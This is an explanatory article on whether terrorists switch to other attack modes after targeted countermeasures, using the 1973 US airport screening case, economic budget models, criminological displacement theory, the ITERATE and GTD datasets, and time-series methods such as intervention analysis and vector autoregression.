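# Substitution among terrorist attack modes after targeted countermeasures

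## What substitution between attacks is and why it matters

In the study of terrorism, substitution means that attackers shift to another method, target, place or time after their first choice becomes harder. Criminologists call this displacement. The problem arises whenever a government protects one target among many. Guards and walls at an embassy, for example, may prevent an attack or lead the attackers to target the ambassador's car instead. Much of the research began with airliner hijackings, which spread quickly in the United States at the end of the 1960s and almost stopped when the government began to screen every passenger in January 1973.

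### The hijackings and the question they left

The first recorded hijacking of a US-registered airliner took place on 1 May 1961, when a National Airlines flight from Miami to Key West was diverted to Cuba. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes counted seven more by the end of 1967 and 124 from 1968 to 1972. At first most hijackers wanted transport. In 1969, 96 per cent were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. In late 1971, "parajackers" began demanding a ransom and a parachute, and one of the eighteen who tried this escaped.

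Airports did little to stop hijackers. Even in 1972 a passenger could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had set up a task force in February 1969, which produced a system that combined a behavioural profile of the typical hijacker with a metal detector, as Reighard and Dailey (1978) describe in *Task force deterrence of air piracy*. Eastern Air Lines was using both at some of its terminals by October 1969, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Moments and Milestones Perfecting the People Filter*. From 1 February 1972 the FAA required airlines to screen all passengers but let them choose the method. The permitted methods included the profile or an identity check, according to the National Academies.

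Two violent hijackings that autumn ended the leniency. In October four hijackers bound for Cuba killed a ticket agent, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission lists among the causes of the change. In November three men with guns and grenades seized Southern Airways Flight 49 and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, unless they received $10 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching site, CFR Education, links that threat directly to the FAA's decision to screen all passengers and their hand luggage from 5 January 1973. Landes counted one hijacking in 1973 and ten over the next three years.

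Other counts differ a little. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, included private aircraft and sorted flights by where they took off. They found two US hijackings in 1973 and later peaks of 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, compared with 39 in 1969. They also point out that other measures accompanied screening. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and in February 1973 it agreed with the United States that each would return or prosecute hijackers. The FAA required police at passenger checkpoints that month.

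Hijackings fell, whatever the exact mix of causes, but that does not mean terrorism fell. Landes counted only hijackings, so a group that gave up on aircraft and took hostages in an office building would appear in his figures as a success. When economists later looked at other kinds of attack, they found that some had risen. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama news article, describes the replacement as one for one, which would mean that the detectors changed the type of incident but not the number. This is a journalist's summary of technical work, so one should not rely on it too heavily.

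Official assessments of airport screening leave the same gap. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the practice "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reported that metal detectors reduce hijackings but that assassinations and other attacks may replace them. It also reported that almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures exist. A government can therefore spend heavily on a measure that reduces the attacks it targets without knowing whether it has made people safer.

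### The basic terms

Six terms recur in this literature.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack mode | A method of attack | Hijacking is one mode; kidnapping, assassination and bombing are others |
| Target hardening | Physical or procedural protection that makes a particular target or attack mode harder, costlier or riskier to attempt | A metal detector at the boarding gate |
| Substitution | A shift of effort to another mode, target, place or time after the first became harder | A group that cannot get guns onto an aircraft seizes an office and its staff |
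| Complements | Attack modes that rise and fall together, so that making one harder also reduces the other | A cell that carries out both hijackings and embassy seizures breaks up once hijacking stops paying |
| Diffusion of benefits | A fall in attacks that the countermeasure did not target | A project against commercial burglary also reduces shoplifting |
| Substitution rate | The rise in other attacks divided by the fall in the targeted attacks | Targeted attacks fall by 100 and others rise by 50, so the rate is 0.5 |

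Target hardening is a defensive policy. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of the economic research, distinguishes defensive measures, which increase the resources an attack requires or lower its chance of success, from offensive measures, which target the group. The distinction matters for substitution because losing weapons or people leaves a group with fewer resources for every mode of attack, while a metal detector removes only one of its options.

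Diffusion of benefits is easily confused with complementarity, which is a relation between two attack modes. Diffusion is an outcome and can occur within a single mode, as when burglary also falls in the streets next to those the police were watching.

The substitution rate, *s*, is the rise in other attacks divided by the fall in targeted attacks, *F*. The net fall in attacks is therefore *F* × (1 − *s*). At a rate of 0, other attacks have not changed. At 1, they have fully replaced the lost attacks in number, and above 1, the total has risen. If benefits diffuse, so that other attacks also fall, the rate is negative and the net fall is larger than *F*. Both the rise and the fall should be differences from what would have happened without the measure, which nobody can observe. Comparing with the previous year is unreliable if attacks were already rising or falling.

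The rate of substitution also changes the cost of preventing an attack. Landes estimated that deterring one hijacking through screening cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million, depending on how much of the decline in hijackings he credited to other causes. If, for illustration, kidnappings replaced half of the deterred hijackings, the cost of each attack avoided would double, to between about $6.5 million and $18.5 million. If other attacks replaced all of them, the spending would not have reduced the number of attacks.

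The countermeasure could still have reduced harm. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police analysts, calls a shift "benign" when the new offences do less damage than the old ones, and "malign" when it makes matters worse. A robber who turns to petty theft is a benign case. We can't distinguish benign from malign shifts by the attack rate alone, because a murder and a hijacking that ends with everyone walking off the plane in Havana each count as one attack.

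### The forms a shift can take

The same guide lists five forms of displacement: in time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. For terrorism it is simpler to treat tactic and offence together as the method of attack, and to add a change of perpetrator, which some lists include:

- Method: hijackers turn to kidnapping.
- Target: attackers leave the embassy building alone and shoot its staff on their way to work.
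- Place: a group attacks a country's citizens abroad, where they have less protection.
- Time: a cell waits until the extra guards have gone home.
- Perpetrator: one group stops and another takes up the same kind of attack.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would exclude the last item. It uses "displacement" only for offenders who change what they do so they can continue, and calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement". That definition is reasonable, but the distinction makes little difference when judging a countermeasure, because victims are no better off if the offenders are new, and a study that follows only the original group will miss them.

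Substitution between places raises a different problem, because the people who pay for protection are often responsible for only one territory. Guerette's training slides, *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, quote a police officer on offenders who move elsewhere: "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care." A ministry that counts only terrorist attacks on its own soil in effect follows the same rule, though few governments would state it so bluntly.

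Attackers can also learn to beat the new defence, which criminologists call adaptation. *Policing Terrorism*, a handbook for police chiefs from the COPS Office of the US Justice Department, gives the example of steering-column locks, which reduced car theft in the 1970s. Thieves learned to defeat them, and manufacturers responded with alarms and immobilisers. The plot to carry liquid explosives onto aircraft bound for the United States followed the same pattern, because screening at the time let liquids through. The handbook treats adaptation as separate from displacement and more serious, but the two can overlap. Some thieves now break into houses to steal car keys, which gets them round the lock but is also a burglary, and a count of car thefts would not include the burglary. Adaptation also takes time, so a measure can look excellent for its first few years and much worse after ten.

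### Two research traditions

Economists treat substitution as a rational choice. Landes applied Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which a person weighs the gains from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment, to would-be hijackers. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler applied similar reasoning to a group that divides limited money, weapons and people among several kinds of attack, much as a firm divides its budget. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, argued that if one mode becomes harder or riskier, a rational group will move into others. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, then examined quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 for transnational terrorism, meaning terrorism whose perpetrators, victims, targets or location involve more than one country. They found complements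 as well as substitutes, so they do not claim that every thwarted attack reappears elsewhere. Enders nevertheless concluded from the work, as he told Bocchino, that defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism and that governments do better to cut off a group's weapons, funds and recruits.

Situational crime prevention focuses more on changing the settings in which crime happens than on the people who commit it, as ProtectUK, a British police site on counter-terrorism, explains. Clarke and Newman (2006) applied this approach to terrorism in *Outsmarting the terrorists*, which includes a chapter on airliner hijacking. On this view, an attack depends on particular conditions, such as a target within reach and a way in, and a group that loses one opportunity needs more work to find another. It may have spent months on reconnaissance that is useless anywhere else. The COPS Office handbook,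 which takes its hijacking figures from Clarke and Newman, concludes that displacement certainly happens but not in most cases, and tells police chiefs to ignore the "displacement doomsters". Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, tested the idea more rigorously on terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They also hold that displacement is "far from inevitable", but their results were mixed, with displacement in some kinds of attack and diffusion in others.

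The handbook claims more than its evidence supports. It points out that neither hijackings abroad nor bombings of aircraft increased after 1973. This is relevant, but other kinds of attack might have increased, including kidnappings and assassinations. Its account of the World Trade Center has a similar weakness. The handbook notes that after the 1993 truck bomb failed to bring down the towers, the attackers kept the same target and found a new weapon rather than looking for a less protected target. That counts against the idea that terrorists move to the least protected targets, but it is also a catastrophic example of a change in attack mode.

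The two sides probably disagree partly because they have different offenders in mind. A man who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba would gain nothing from an assassination. If he cannot board with a gun, he will most likely stay at home, and most of the American hijackers of 1969 were of this kind. A group that hijacks planes to free prisoners or win attention can pursue the same goals in several other ways. Consistent with this, Dugan and colleagues found that the policies they studied reduced hijackings by people without terrorist motives but had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists. Total hijackings can therefore fall sharply even if there is a good deal of substitution among the few offenders who worry governments most.

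### The order of the judgement

Neither tradition is enough to predict what a given measure will do. Someone who has to decide whether it reduced harm or only moved it should begin by predicting the shift, asking what the attackers want and which other attacks would serve that purpose with the people and weapons they already have. The prediction should come before the data, because it determines which figures to collect and guards against picking out afterwards whichever kind of attack happened to go up. The next step is to measure all the kinds of attack identified in the prediction, including those that might have fallen, along with the targeted kind. Different kinds of attack cannot simply be added together to measure total harm, so each needs a harm weight, the average damage per attack.

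It makes sense to choose defences only after that. A high substitution rate may be a reason to protect the next most attractive target as well, or to spend any additional money on cutting off the group's funding and recruits. It is not in itself a reason to remove the metal detectors, because the attacks that replaced the hijackings may do less damage and the hijackers might come back.

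## Predicting where attackers will turn when one method becomes harder

Predicting a shift between attack methods requires both the economists' approach and the criminologists', because a group's budget limits the size of the shift and the nature of the attacks largely determines which method the group turns to.

### A group with a budget

*Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) describes a group with limited resources, *R*, which include its money and its members' time. The group divides *R* between violence and legal activity, such as issuing propaganda or gaining a foothold in a country, and then divides the violent share among attack modes.

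The split between legal and violent activity is a gamble. Legal work brings a certain gain, while an attack succeeds with probability π and otherwise fails. The group chooses the split that gives it the highest expected utility:

E(U) = π × U(wealth after success) + (1 − π) × U(wealth after failure)

"Wealth" is a monetary equivalent for whatever the group values, which is mostly political. After a success, it consists of the group's existing assets, the gain from legal work and the gain from the attack. After a failure, the gain from the attack is replaced by a loss, which includes the wasted resources, the years that members spend in prison and the cost of training their replacements. Extra resources bring diminishing returns, so a tenth attack in a month adds less than the first. Governments can lower π by posting guards, and can increase the loss from failure through longer sentences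 and extradition.

A terrorist group divides its resources among attack modes so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If the last dollar spent on kidnapping brought more than the last dollar spent on hijacking, the group could gain by shifting money from hijacking to kidnapping. Metal detectors reduce the expected gain from each dollar spent on hijacking, which makes the other modes relatively cheaper.

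The "price" of an attack in this model depends on its chance of success as well as on what the group spends on guns and tickets. Suppose a hijacking attempt costs 10 and always succeeds. If detectors then stop two attempts in three, each successful hijacking costs 30 on average, even though each attempt still costs 10. Money may also not be a group's main constraint. The bomb that exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993 cost about $400 and did $550 million of damage, according to figures cited in Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003). For an attack like that, the scarce resource is probably people who can build a bomb without getting caught.

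*The 'Price' of Terrorism* (Phillips, 2005) objected that nobody had defined this price in an economically meaningful way. Its own model defines the price as the political influence a group can expect from its resources, rather than the cost of an attack. In that model, higher security goes with a lower price of terrorism. This appears to contradict other work, but a group's resources can lose value precisely because each attack has become more expensive.

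### One price rise, three outcomes

A hypothetical group has *R* = 120 to spend each year and spends it all on attacks. A hijacking costs 10 and a kidnapping 5. The group's response to a price rise depends on its elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily it exchanges one mode for the other. If hijacking becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to kidnapping, the ratio of hijackings to kidnappings falls by about σ per cent. σ differs from the substitution rate, *s*, which compares the changes in the number of attacks.

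With prices *p*, a standard formula gives the number of attacks of mode *i*:

nᵢ = R × pᵢ^(−σ) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1−σ)

With σ = 2, the sum below the division sign is 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.3. The group carries out 120 × 1/100 ÷ 0.3 = 4 hijackings and 120 × 1/25 ÷ 0.3 = 16 kidnappings, which together cost 120. Airport screening then raises the price of a hijacking to 30, and the sum falls to 0.233. Hijackings fall to 0.57 a year and kidnappings rise to 20.6, so the total number of attacks rises from 20 to about 21.

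The same price rise has quite different effects at other values of σ:

| σ | Hijackings | Kidnappings | All attacks | Spending on hijacking | Substitution rate, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 → 0.57 | 16 → 20.6 | 20 → 21.1 | 40 → 17 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 6 → 2 | 12 → 12 | 18 → 14 | 60 → 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 → 2.8 | 9.9 → 7.0 | 17.0 → 9.8 | 70 → 85 | −0.71 |

As the spending column shows, kidnappings rise only if the group spends less on hijacking than before, which leaves more money for kidnapping. At σ = 2, it gives up most of its hijackings and frees 23 for kidnapping. At σ = 0.5, kidnappings can't fully replace hijackings, so the group spends 85 on fewer than three hijackings and cuts back on kidnapping to afford them.

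The group is equally rational in all three cases, so rational choice alone doesn't imply substitution, although writers on terrorism often treat the two as the same idea. Anderton and Carter (2005) make the general argument using the Slutsky equation, a standard microeconomic result that separates two effects of a price change. The substitution effect shifts the group towards whatever has become relatively cheaper. The income effect arises because the group's resources no longer cover what it used to do, and it usually reduces the group's use of every mode.

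Both effects operate when σ = 0.5. The group would need a budget of about 261 to maintain its old mix of 7.0 hijackings and 9.9 kidnappings at the new price. If a sponsor made up the difference, kidnappings would rise to 15.1 through the substitution effect alone. Without a sponsor, the budget stays at 120 and kidnappings fall to 7.0.

For small changes in the price of hijacking, the formula implies that each 1 per cent rise changes kidnappings by (σ − 1) per cent multiplied by hijacking's share of the budget. The two effects cancel out at σ = 1, which is why kidnappings stay at 12 in that case. A shift can be hard to see when hijacking's share is small. If a group spends 2 per cent of its budget on hijacking and σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in the price of hijacking increases kidnappings by only 0.02 per cent. The substitution rate could still be above 1, but the extra kidnappings would be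 hard to distinguish from the normal variation in a much larger series.

Readers who compare studies should check how each one defines "substitutes". *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) cites the textbook definition, which uses the compensated effect, meaning the substitution effect alone. By that definition, hijacking and kidnapping are substitutes in every row of the table, even where both fall. But a countermeasure such as a metal detector also reduces what terrorists can do with their resources, so it should be judged by its full effect, which makes the two modes complements at σ = 0.5.

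Modes can also be complements because one makes the other more effective. Gleditsch and colleagues give the example of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, whose suicide bombings in the capital drew government effort away from the fighting in the north. Comparing terrorism and civil war more widely, they found little evidence that one strictly replaces the other and more that rebels increasingly combine them. Complementary attacks can even come from different perpetrators. Sandler regards the anthrax letters of 2001 as complementary to the hijackings of 11 September, because whoever sent them took advantage of a public that was already frightened. If he is right, preventing the hijackings would also have made the letters less worthwhile.

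### Cutting the budget instead of raising a price

A government can take away some of the group's resources instead of making one mode require more of them. Suppose raids and frozen bank accounts reduce *R* from 120 to 90. Under the formula, the number of attacks of each mode then falls by a quarter, whatever the value of σ. At σ = 2 the group carries out 3 hijackings and 12 kidnappings, a total of 15, compared with 21.1 when each hijacking requires more resources.

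This reasoning is behind Enders's advice to go after a group's weapons, funds and recruits. The advice is sound within the model, but a real group may not meet the model's assumptions.

A retaliatory raid can reduce a terrorist group's resources (*R*) without weakening its motives. Enders and Sandler recognise that a raid may make violence seem more worthwhile as a protest, in which case the group will move resources from legal activities into attacks. The raid then reduces *R* but increases the share of it spent on violence, and the model can't be used to predict which effect will be larger.

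The formula also treats every attack as an expense, although some attacks bring in money. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, report that after governments moved against terrorist finance, groups soon found new sources of funds, including ransoms from kidnapping. A cut in resources can therefore push a group towards a particular mode, much as a price change would. Analysts should look at kidnappings separately after a financial crackdown, because they may not fall along with other attacks.

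A group also doesn't have to spend all its resources in the year it receives them. According to Bocchino, Enders and Sandler found that groups use up weapons, funds and recruits when they attack often, then replenish them during quiet periods. A group that finds hijacking too expensive may save its money and strike later. The first year's figures would then show fewer hijackings and no rise in other attacks, making the countermeasure look more effective than it was.

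*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* lists a third type of policy, which makes nonviolent action cheaper. The same arithmetic applies in the budget model, so this policy could either reduce attacks or increase them. Suppose a government lifts restrictions on a movement's newspaper and the cost of each copy halves. If the movement prints three times as many copies, it spends more on the paper and has less for attacks. If it prints only a few more, it has money left over, and some of that may go on bombs. The policy may still be a good one, since it could also change what people in the movement want.

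### Why a kidnapping may be no substitute for a hijacking

Criminologists have argued for decades against the view that crime simply moves when it is blocked. Barnes traces the belief that displacement is inevitable to "hydraulic" theories, in which offenders feel almost compelled to offend and find another opportunity when one is blocked. The economists' model isn't hydraulic in that sense, because a group can always put its resources into legal work. My example of an invented group is hydraulic, because it assumes a fixed 120 for attacks, and people often make the same assumption when they talk casually about substitution.

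That assumption matters a good deal, because a modest shift away from violence can remove nearly all of the substitution. The POP Center's *Step 12*, a guide for crime analysts, points out that bank robbers don't need a fixed income from crime, so if robbery becomes difficult and risky they may commit fewer robberies and live on less. If the group with σ = 2 similarly responds to harder hijacking by moving a fifth of its 120 into legal work, it carries out 16.5 kidnappings instead of 20.6, and the substitution rate drops from 1.33 to 0.13.

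Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits particular to each kind of crime. Offenders choose among crimes by these properties, so someone willing and able to commit one crime may not want to commit another. Clarke and Newman (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism*, likewise argue that each form of terrorist attack has its own structure of opportunities and needs its own analysis.

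Attack modes differ greatly, and someone with the nerve for one may lack the patience or technical skill for another, or may think it wrong. A hijacker has to threaten a cabin full of people and then negotiate in public while surrounded by police, but it may all be over in a day. Kidnappers need a hiding place, guards, food and a safe way to send demands, perhaps for months. A bomber needs explosives and someone who understands them, but may never see a victim. An assassin needs to know one person's movements and gains nothing to bargain with.

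Attacks also serve different purposes. Conrad and Greene argue that groups choose tactics partly to distinguish their "brand" from those of competitors. A group known for spectacular hijackings might gain little from kidnappings if three of its rivals already carry them out, even if kidnapping is no harder than before.

Many groups can also carry out only a few kinds of attack. If the invented group only knows how to hijack, its 120 buys 12 hijackings at the old price and 4 at the new one, and no other attacks replace the lost eight. It could learn to kidnap, but if training a team costs 100, it would have 20 left in the first year, enough for four kidnappings in place of the four hijackings. It could not carry out 24 kidnappings until the second year. A group that expects the police to break it up by then has little reason to train a team.

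### The economists' reply

Economists can accept most of this and keep the model. If attacks differ in the skills they need and the purposes they serve, σ will be higher between modes that are more alike. According to Bocchino's account of the research, attackers move to similar types of attack, and hijackers turn to kidnapping, which is also logistically complicated. Both give a group hostages to exchange for prisoners, money or publicity. On this view, forms of hostage-taking should substitute for one another more than any of them does for bombing.

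The formula has to be modified to express this. With a single σ and three or more modes, a rise in the price of hijacking changes every other mode by the same percentage, so letter bombs would increase as fast as kidnappings. The usual solution is to group modes into families. Suppose the group has another 80 to spend on bombings, and σ is 2 within hostage-taking but 1 between hostage-taking and bombing. Spending on each family then stays the same, so kidnappings rise by 29 per cent, from 16 to 20.6, and bombings don't change.

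One argument against the claim that groups can use only a few attack methods is that they can learn from one another. Enders and Sandler point out that left-wing and Palestinian groups have trained together and that groups copy one another's tactics. A group whose allies already know how to kidnap may be able to spend less on training. Sandler adds that terrorists tend to take a long view of their struggle, which would make learning a new method easier to justify. These arguments apply better to a large network with a sponsor than to a small cell working alone.

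The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In *Displacement*, a review of the empirical research on crime, Hesseling concludes that offenders are most likely to shift when they know the alternative targets or when the alternative shares the choice-structuring characteristics of the original crime. Economists make nearly the same prediction about similar attack modes. The two sides still disagree about how many attackers have a close alternative available, and whether those who don't will look for less similar ones or stop.

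### Where to look

An analyst using the economists' approach would list every attack mode that the group or its allies have the resources for, starting with those most similar to the blocked one, and would expect at least one to become more common if the group has kept its money and people. An analyst using the criminologists' approach would start with the people who carried out the blocked attacks. This analyst would look for increases in attacks that involve familiar targets or methods needing the same skills, and for decreases in related kinds of attack. Where no close alternative exists, they would expect the total number of attacks to fall.

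For the American hijackings, this gives different predictions for different hijackers:

| What the hijacker wanted | What else might serve | Where a shift would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Passage to Cuba | A boat, or a flight from another country | Probably not in terrorism figures |
| Ransom for himself | Bank robbery, extortion, kidnapping an executive | Ordinary crime figures |
| Release of prisoners | Kidnapping diplomats, seizing a building | All forms of hostage-taking, at home and abroad |
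| Publicity for a cause | Any attack that draws wide coverage | Every mode, including bombing and assassination |

A switch to other crimes by ransom-seeking hijackers would be easy to miss because Sandler, like most researchers, does not count an incident as terrorism if its only motive is profit. If screening led one of these hijackers to rob banks instead, the robberies would not appear in the data, and analysts would credit screening with preventing crime when it had only changed the type of crime.

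A rise in kidnappings with no change in bombings would fit both views, but other results would help to decide between them. A rise in a mode that shares neither skills nor purpose with hijacking would favour the economists' idea of a common budget, provided the same attackers were responsible. No rise in any mode, although the group had kept its resources, would favour the criminologists, but an economist could answer that σ must have been 1 or less. A model that can fit a rise, a fall and no change is hard to refute, so the analyst should commit to a rough value of σ beforehand, based on the group's past actions and its demands. The analyst can then check that value against estimates from real data.

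The search also has to be narrow enough to be practical. Hesseling notes that some researchers think it may be impossible to confirm or measure displacement when several forms occur at once. Attackers also change tactics for reasons unrelated to security. *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010), a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, emphasises competition between groups, public opinion and political events. If a rival group begins a bombing campaign in the same month an airport installs detectors, a later rise in bombings may be due more to the rival than to the detectors.

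## Measuring the effect on every kind of attack at once

To check a list of attacks that might rise, the analyst needs records that cover all of them consistently for years before and after the countermeasure, and a method that estimates the fall in one kind of attack and the rise in the others together. The methods are reasonably good, but the records are a bigger problem.

### Two records of terrorism

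Most of the economists' work uses ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events), which covers transnational incidents since 1968. Its coders work mainly from news reports. *Using the ITERATE and DOTS Databases* (Flemming, Mickolus and Sandler) reports that the main file now runs to 2024, but a separate file with details of each aircraft hijacking stops at 1987.

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) began with the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security company that logged attacks for clients who wanted to know the risk in different countries. Researchers at the University of Maryland later acquired the records, and a consortium there called START maintains them. The GTD lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. It includes domestic terrorism, which is far more common than international terrorism, as LaFree notes in *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database*.

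| | ITERATE | GTD |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Transnational only | Domestic and transnational |
| Years | 1968 to 2024 | 1970 to 2020, without 1993 |
| Attacks on soldiers | Leaves out those that belong to a war or guerrilla campaign | Includes some |
| Failed attempts | Included, with a code for logistical success | Included if the attackers had set out |
| Threats and hoaxes | Included | Left out unless the attackers took some action |
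| Types of attack | About 25 | 8 |

The two also define terrorism differently. START's *Codebook* (2021) requires an intentional act of violence, or an immediate threat of it, by someone other than a state. The act must also meet two of three criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it aims to influence people beyond the immediate victims; and it falls outside legitimate warfare.

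An analyst can miss a shift by choosing the wrong dataset. If a group stopped hijacking international flights and kidnapped politicians in its own country instead, ITERATE would show the fall in hijackings but not the kidnappings, because it covers only transnational attacks. An analyst who uses ITERATE alone will therefore underestimate the substitution rate wherever local targets are a close alternative.

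The GTD has the right scope for this case, but its hostage figures are doubtful. In *Domestic Versus Transnational Terrorism*, Enders, Sandler and Gaibulloev (2010) sorted its incidents into domestic and transnational ones and found so few domestic hostage-takings before mid-2005 that they suspected miscoding. This matters because the economists expect hijackers to switch to other forms of hostage-taking.

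Changes in a database's coverage can also look like changes in terrorism. Enders and colleagues compared the number of transnational incidents in the two databases. From 1970 to the middle of 1977, ITERATE averaged 94.67 incidents a quarter and the GTD 45.93. The two stayed close until 1991, when the GTD count rose far above ITERATE's. The GTD count fell back sharply in 1998, when new coders took over with a different procedure. Nobody documented the reason for the early gap, but Pinkerton may have had too few staff or may have recorded the first years late.

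The GTD count grew quickly from 1970 into the early 1980s. If this was only because Pinkerton's staff were getting better at finding attacks, most kinds of attack would still appear to rise after the introduction of metal detectors in January 1973, and researchers could mistake that rise for substitution.

Enders and colleagues suggest multiplying the GTD figures by 2.06 for the early period and by 0.52 for 1991 to 1997, to bring them into line with ITERATE. They apply the same factors to domestic incidents, assuming that the coders' errors affected domestic and transnational incidents in the same proportion. The correction is sensible, but the adjusted figures can't serve as an independent check on ITERATE for those years.

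START gives similar warnings about its own data. Its collection method changed at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012. These changes may partly account for differences in attack levels before and after those dates, and START's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises researchers to adjust their models for this. Pinkerton lost the index cards for 1993, and Maryland staff later found sources for only about 15 per cent of that year's estimated attacks. START lost its funding partway through collecting the 2021 data, so researchers can't use the GTD to assess any measure introduced since.

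ITERATE is more consistent, though probably not perfectly so. Enders and Sandler report that its most important source until early 1996 was a US government service that translated foreign news. The number of fatal incidents in ITERATE fell over the next few years. Losing that source may explain some of the fall, although coders are less likely to miss a killing than a bomb threat.

The GTD also omits foiled plots, because it includes an attack only if the attackers were "out the door", in START's phrase. A man whom guards stop at the airport with a gun would count as a failed attack, but a cell that police arrest while it is buying explosives would not count. Suppose airport screening leads a group to plan four kidnappings and the police break up two of them beforehand. The database would show a rise of two, which is the right number for judging the harm done but understates how far the group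 shifted. The other two kidnappings could appear if the police relaxed. Separate lists of plots can help fill this gap. *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks*, the project behind *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, examined 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017.

### Choosing what to count, and how often

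Analysts should choose attack categories that fit the substitution they predict, and the database's own categories may not. The GTD groups hijackings of aircraft, buses, trains and ships together. If airport screening led hijackers to seize buses instead, the GTD total for hijacking might not change, and the analyst would conclude that screening had failed. Under ITERATE's finer categories, the same events would appear as a fall in one type of attack and a rise in another.

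Very fine categories are also a problem, because many of them contain almost no attacks. Analysts usually compromise by keeping the targeted mode separate and grouping the others by shared skills and purposes. In a study of hijacking, the other groups might be other hostage-taking, assassination, and bombing. Threats and hoaxes should be left out of the total. Enders and Sandler found that incidents without casualties, which are largely threats, hoaxes, and small bombs, were close to random noise once they had removed the trend. Fatal incidents were the most predictable, and coders probably record them most completely. But counting only fatal incidents excludes most hijackings and many kidnappings, which is a serious problem if the study is about those attacks.

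Analysts also have to decide what counts as one attack. Under the GTD's rules, four truck bombs that explode at nearly the same time in different parts of a city are four incidents, while a hijacking in which the hijackers shoot two policemen is one. If a group sets off those four bombs instead of carrying out one hijacking, the substitution rate is 4, mostly because of the counting rule.

Most of the time-series studies use quarterly counts. Enders and Sandler chose quarters over weeks or days because shorter periods produce many zeros, which don't fit their models' assumption of normally distributed errors. Annual counts would get rid of the zeros but leave too few observations, because 21 years of data give 84 quarterly counts but only 21 annual ones. Even quarters can be too short for one country. Landes counted 11 American hijackings in the four years after screening began, so at least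 five of those 16 quarters had none. This is one reason to use worldwide data, although much of the world then had different security.

### One kind of attack at a time

Intervention analysis, also called interrupted time series, tests whether a series changed its level or trend when a policy began. In its simplest form, the number of attacks in a quarter depends on the number in the previous quarter and on the policy:

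yₜ = a + b × yₜ₋₁ + c × Dₜ + eₜ

Here *D* is a dummy variable that equals 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, and *e* covers everything else that affects the count. The coefficient *c* is the effect in the first quarter. Because attacks in one quarter carry over into the next at rate *b*, the effect builds up to *c* ÷ (1 − *b*) in the long run.

Enders and Sandler applied this approach to all transnational incidents from 1970 to mid-1996 that caused at least one death. They estimated *c* for airport metal detectors at 5.62 and *b* at 0.406, so the long-run effect was 5.62 ÷ (1 − 0.406), or about 9.5 more fatal incidents a quarter. They read this as a shift from hijackings to deadlier attacks, but the series combines all kinds of attack, so it can't show which kind rose.

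The dummy can rise from 0 to 1 in steps. Airports outside the United States took most of 1973 to install detectors, so an earlier study by Enders, Sandler and Cauley set the variable at ¼ in the first quarter, ½ in the second, ¾ in the third and 1 from the fourth onward. Other effects are temporary. A retaliatory raid, for example, may change the number of attacks for only a few months, and a dummy that stays at 1 would average that effect with years in which there was none.

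A model of hijackings alone can show that hijackings fell, but not whether other attacks rose. Estimating a separate model for each kind of attack would probably reveal a large shift. But separate models leave out any influence of last quarter's hijackings on this quarter's kidnappings, so an analyst using them can get the timing of a shift wrong and cannot tell how it came about.

### Several kinds of attack together

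A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each kind of attack, and each equation includes the past values of all the series and the policy dummies. Enders and Sandler's 1993 study was the first to apply this method to several attack modes and the policies against them.

An invented case with two series shows how it works. Let y₁ be the change in hijackings in a quarter and y₂ the change in other hostage events, both compared with what would have happened without airport screening. *D* is 1 from the quarter when screening begins. Suppose the estimates are:

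y₁ = 0.4 × y₁(last quarter) − 3D

y₂ = −0.2 × y₁(last quarter) + 0.5 × y₂(last quarter) + 0.5D

In the first quarter there is no earlier change to carry over, so hijackings fall by 3 and other hostage events rise by 0.5. In the second quarter, hijackings are down by 0.4 × 3 + 3 = 4.2. Other hostage events are up by 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.35. The later quarters follow in the same way:

| Quarter | Hijackings | Other hostage events | Both together | Substitution rate |
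|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | +0.50 | −2.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −4.20 | +1.35 | −2.85 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −4.68 | +2.02 | −2.67 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −4.87 | +2.44 | −2.43 | 0.50 |
| 8 | −5.00 | +2.96 | −2.04 | 0.59 |
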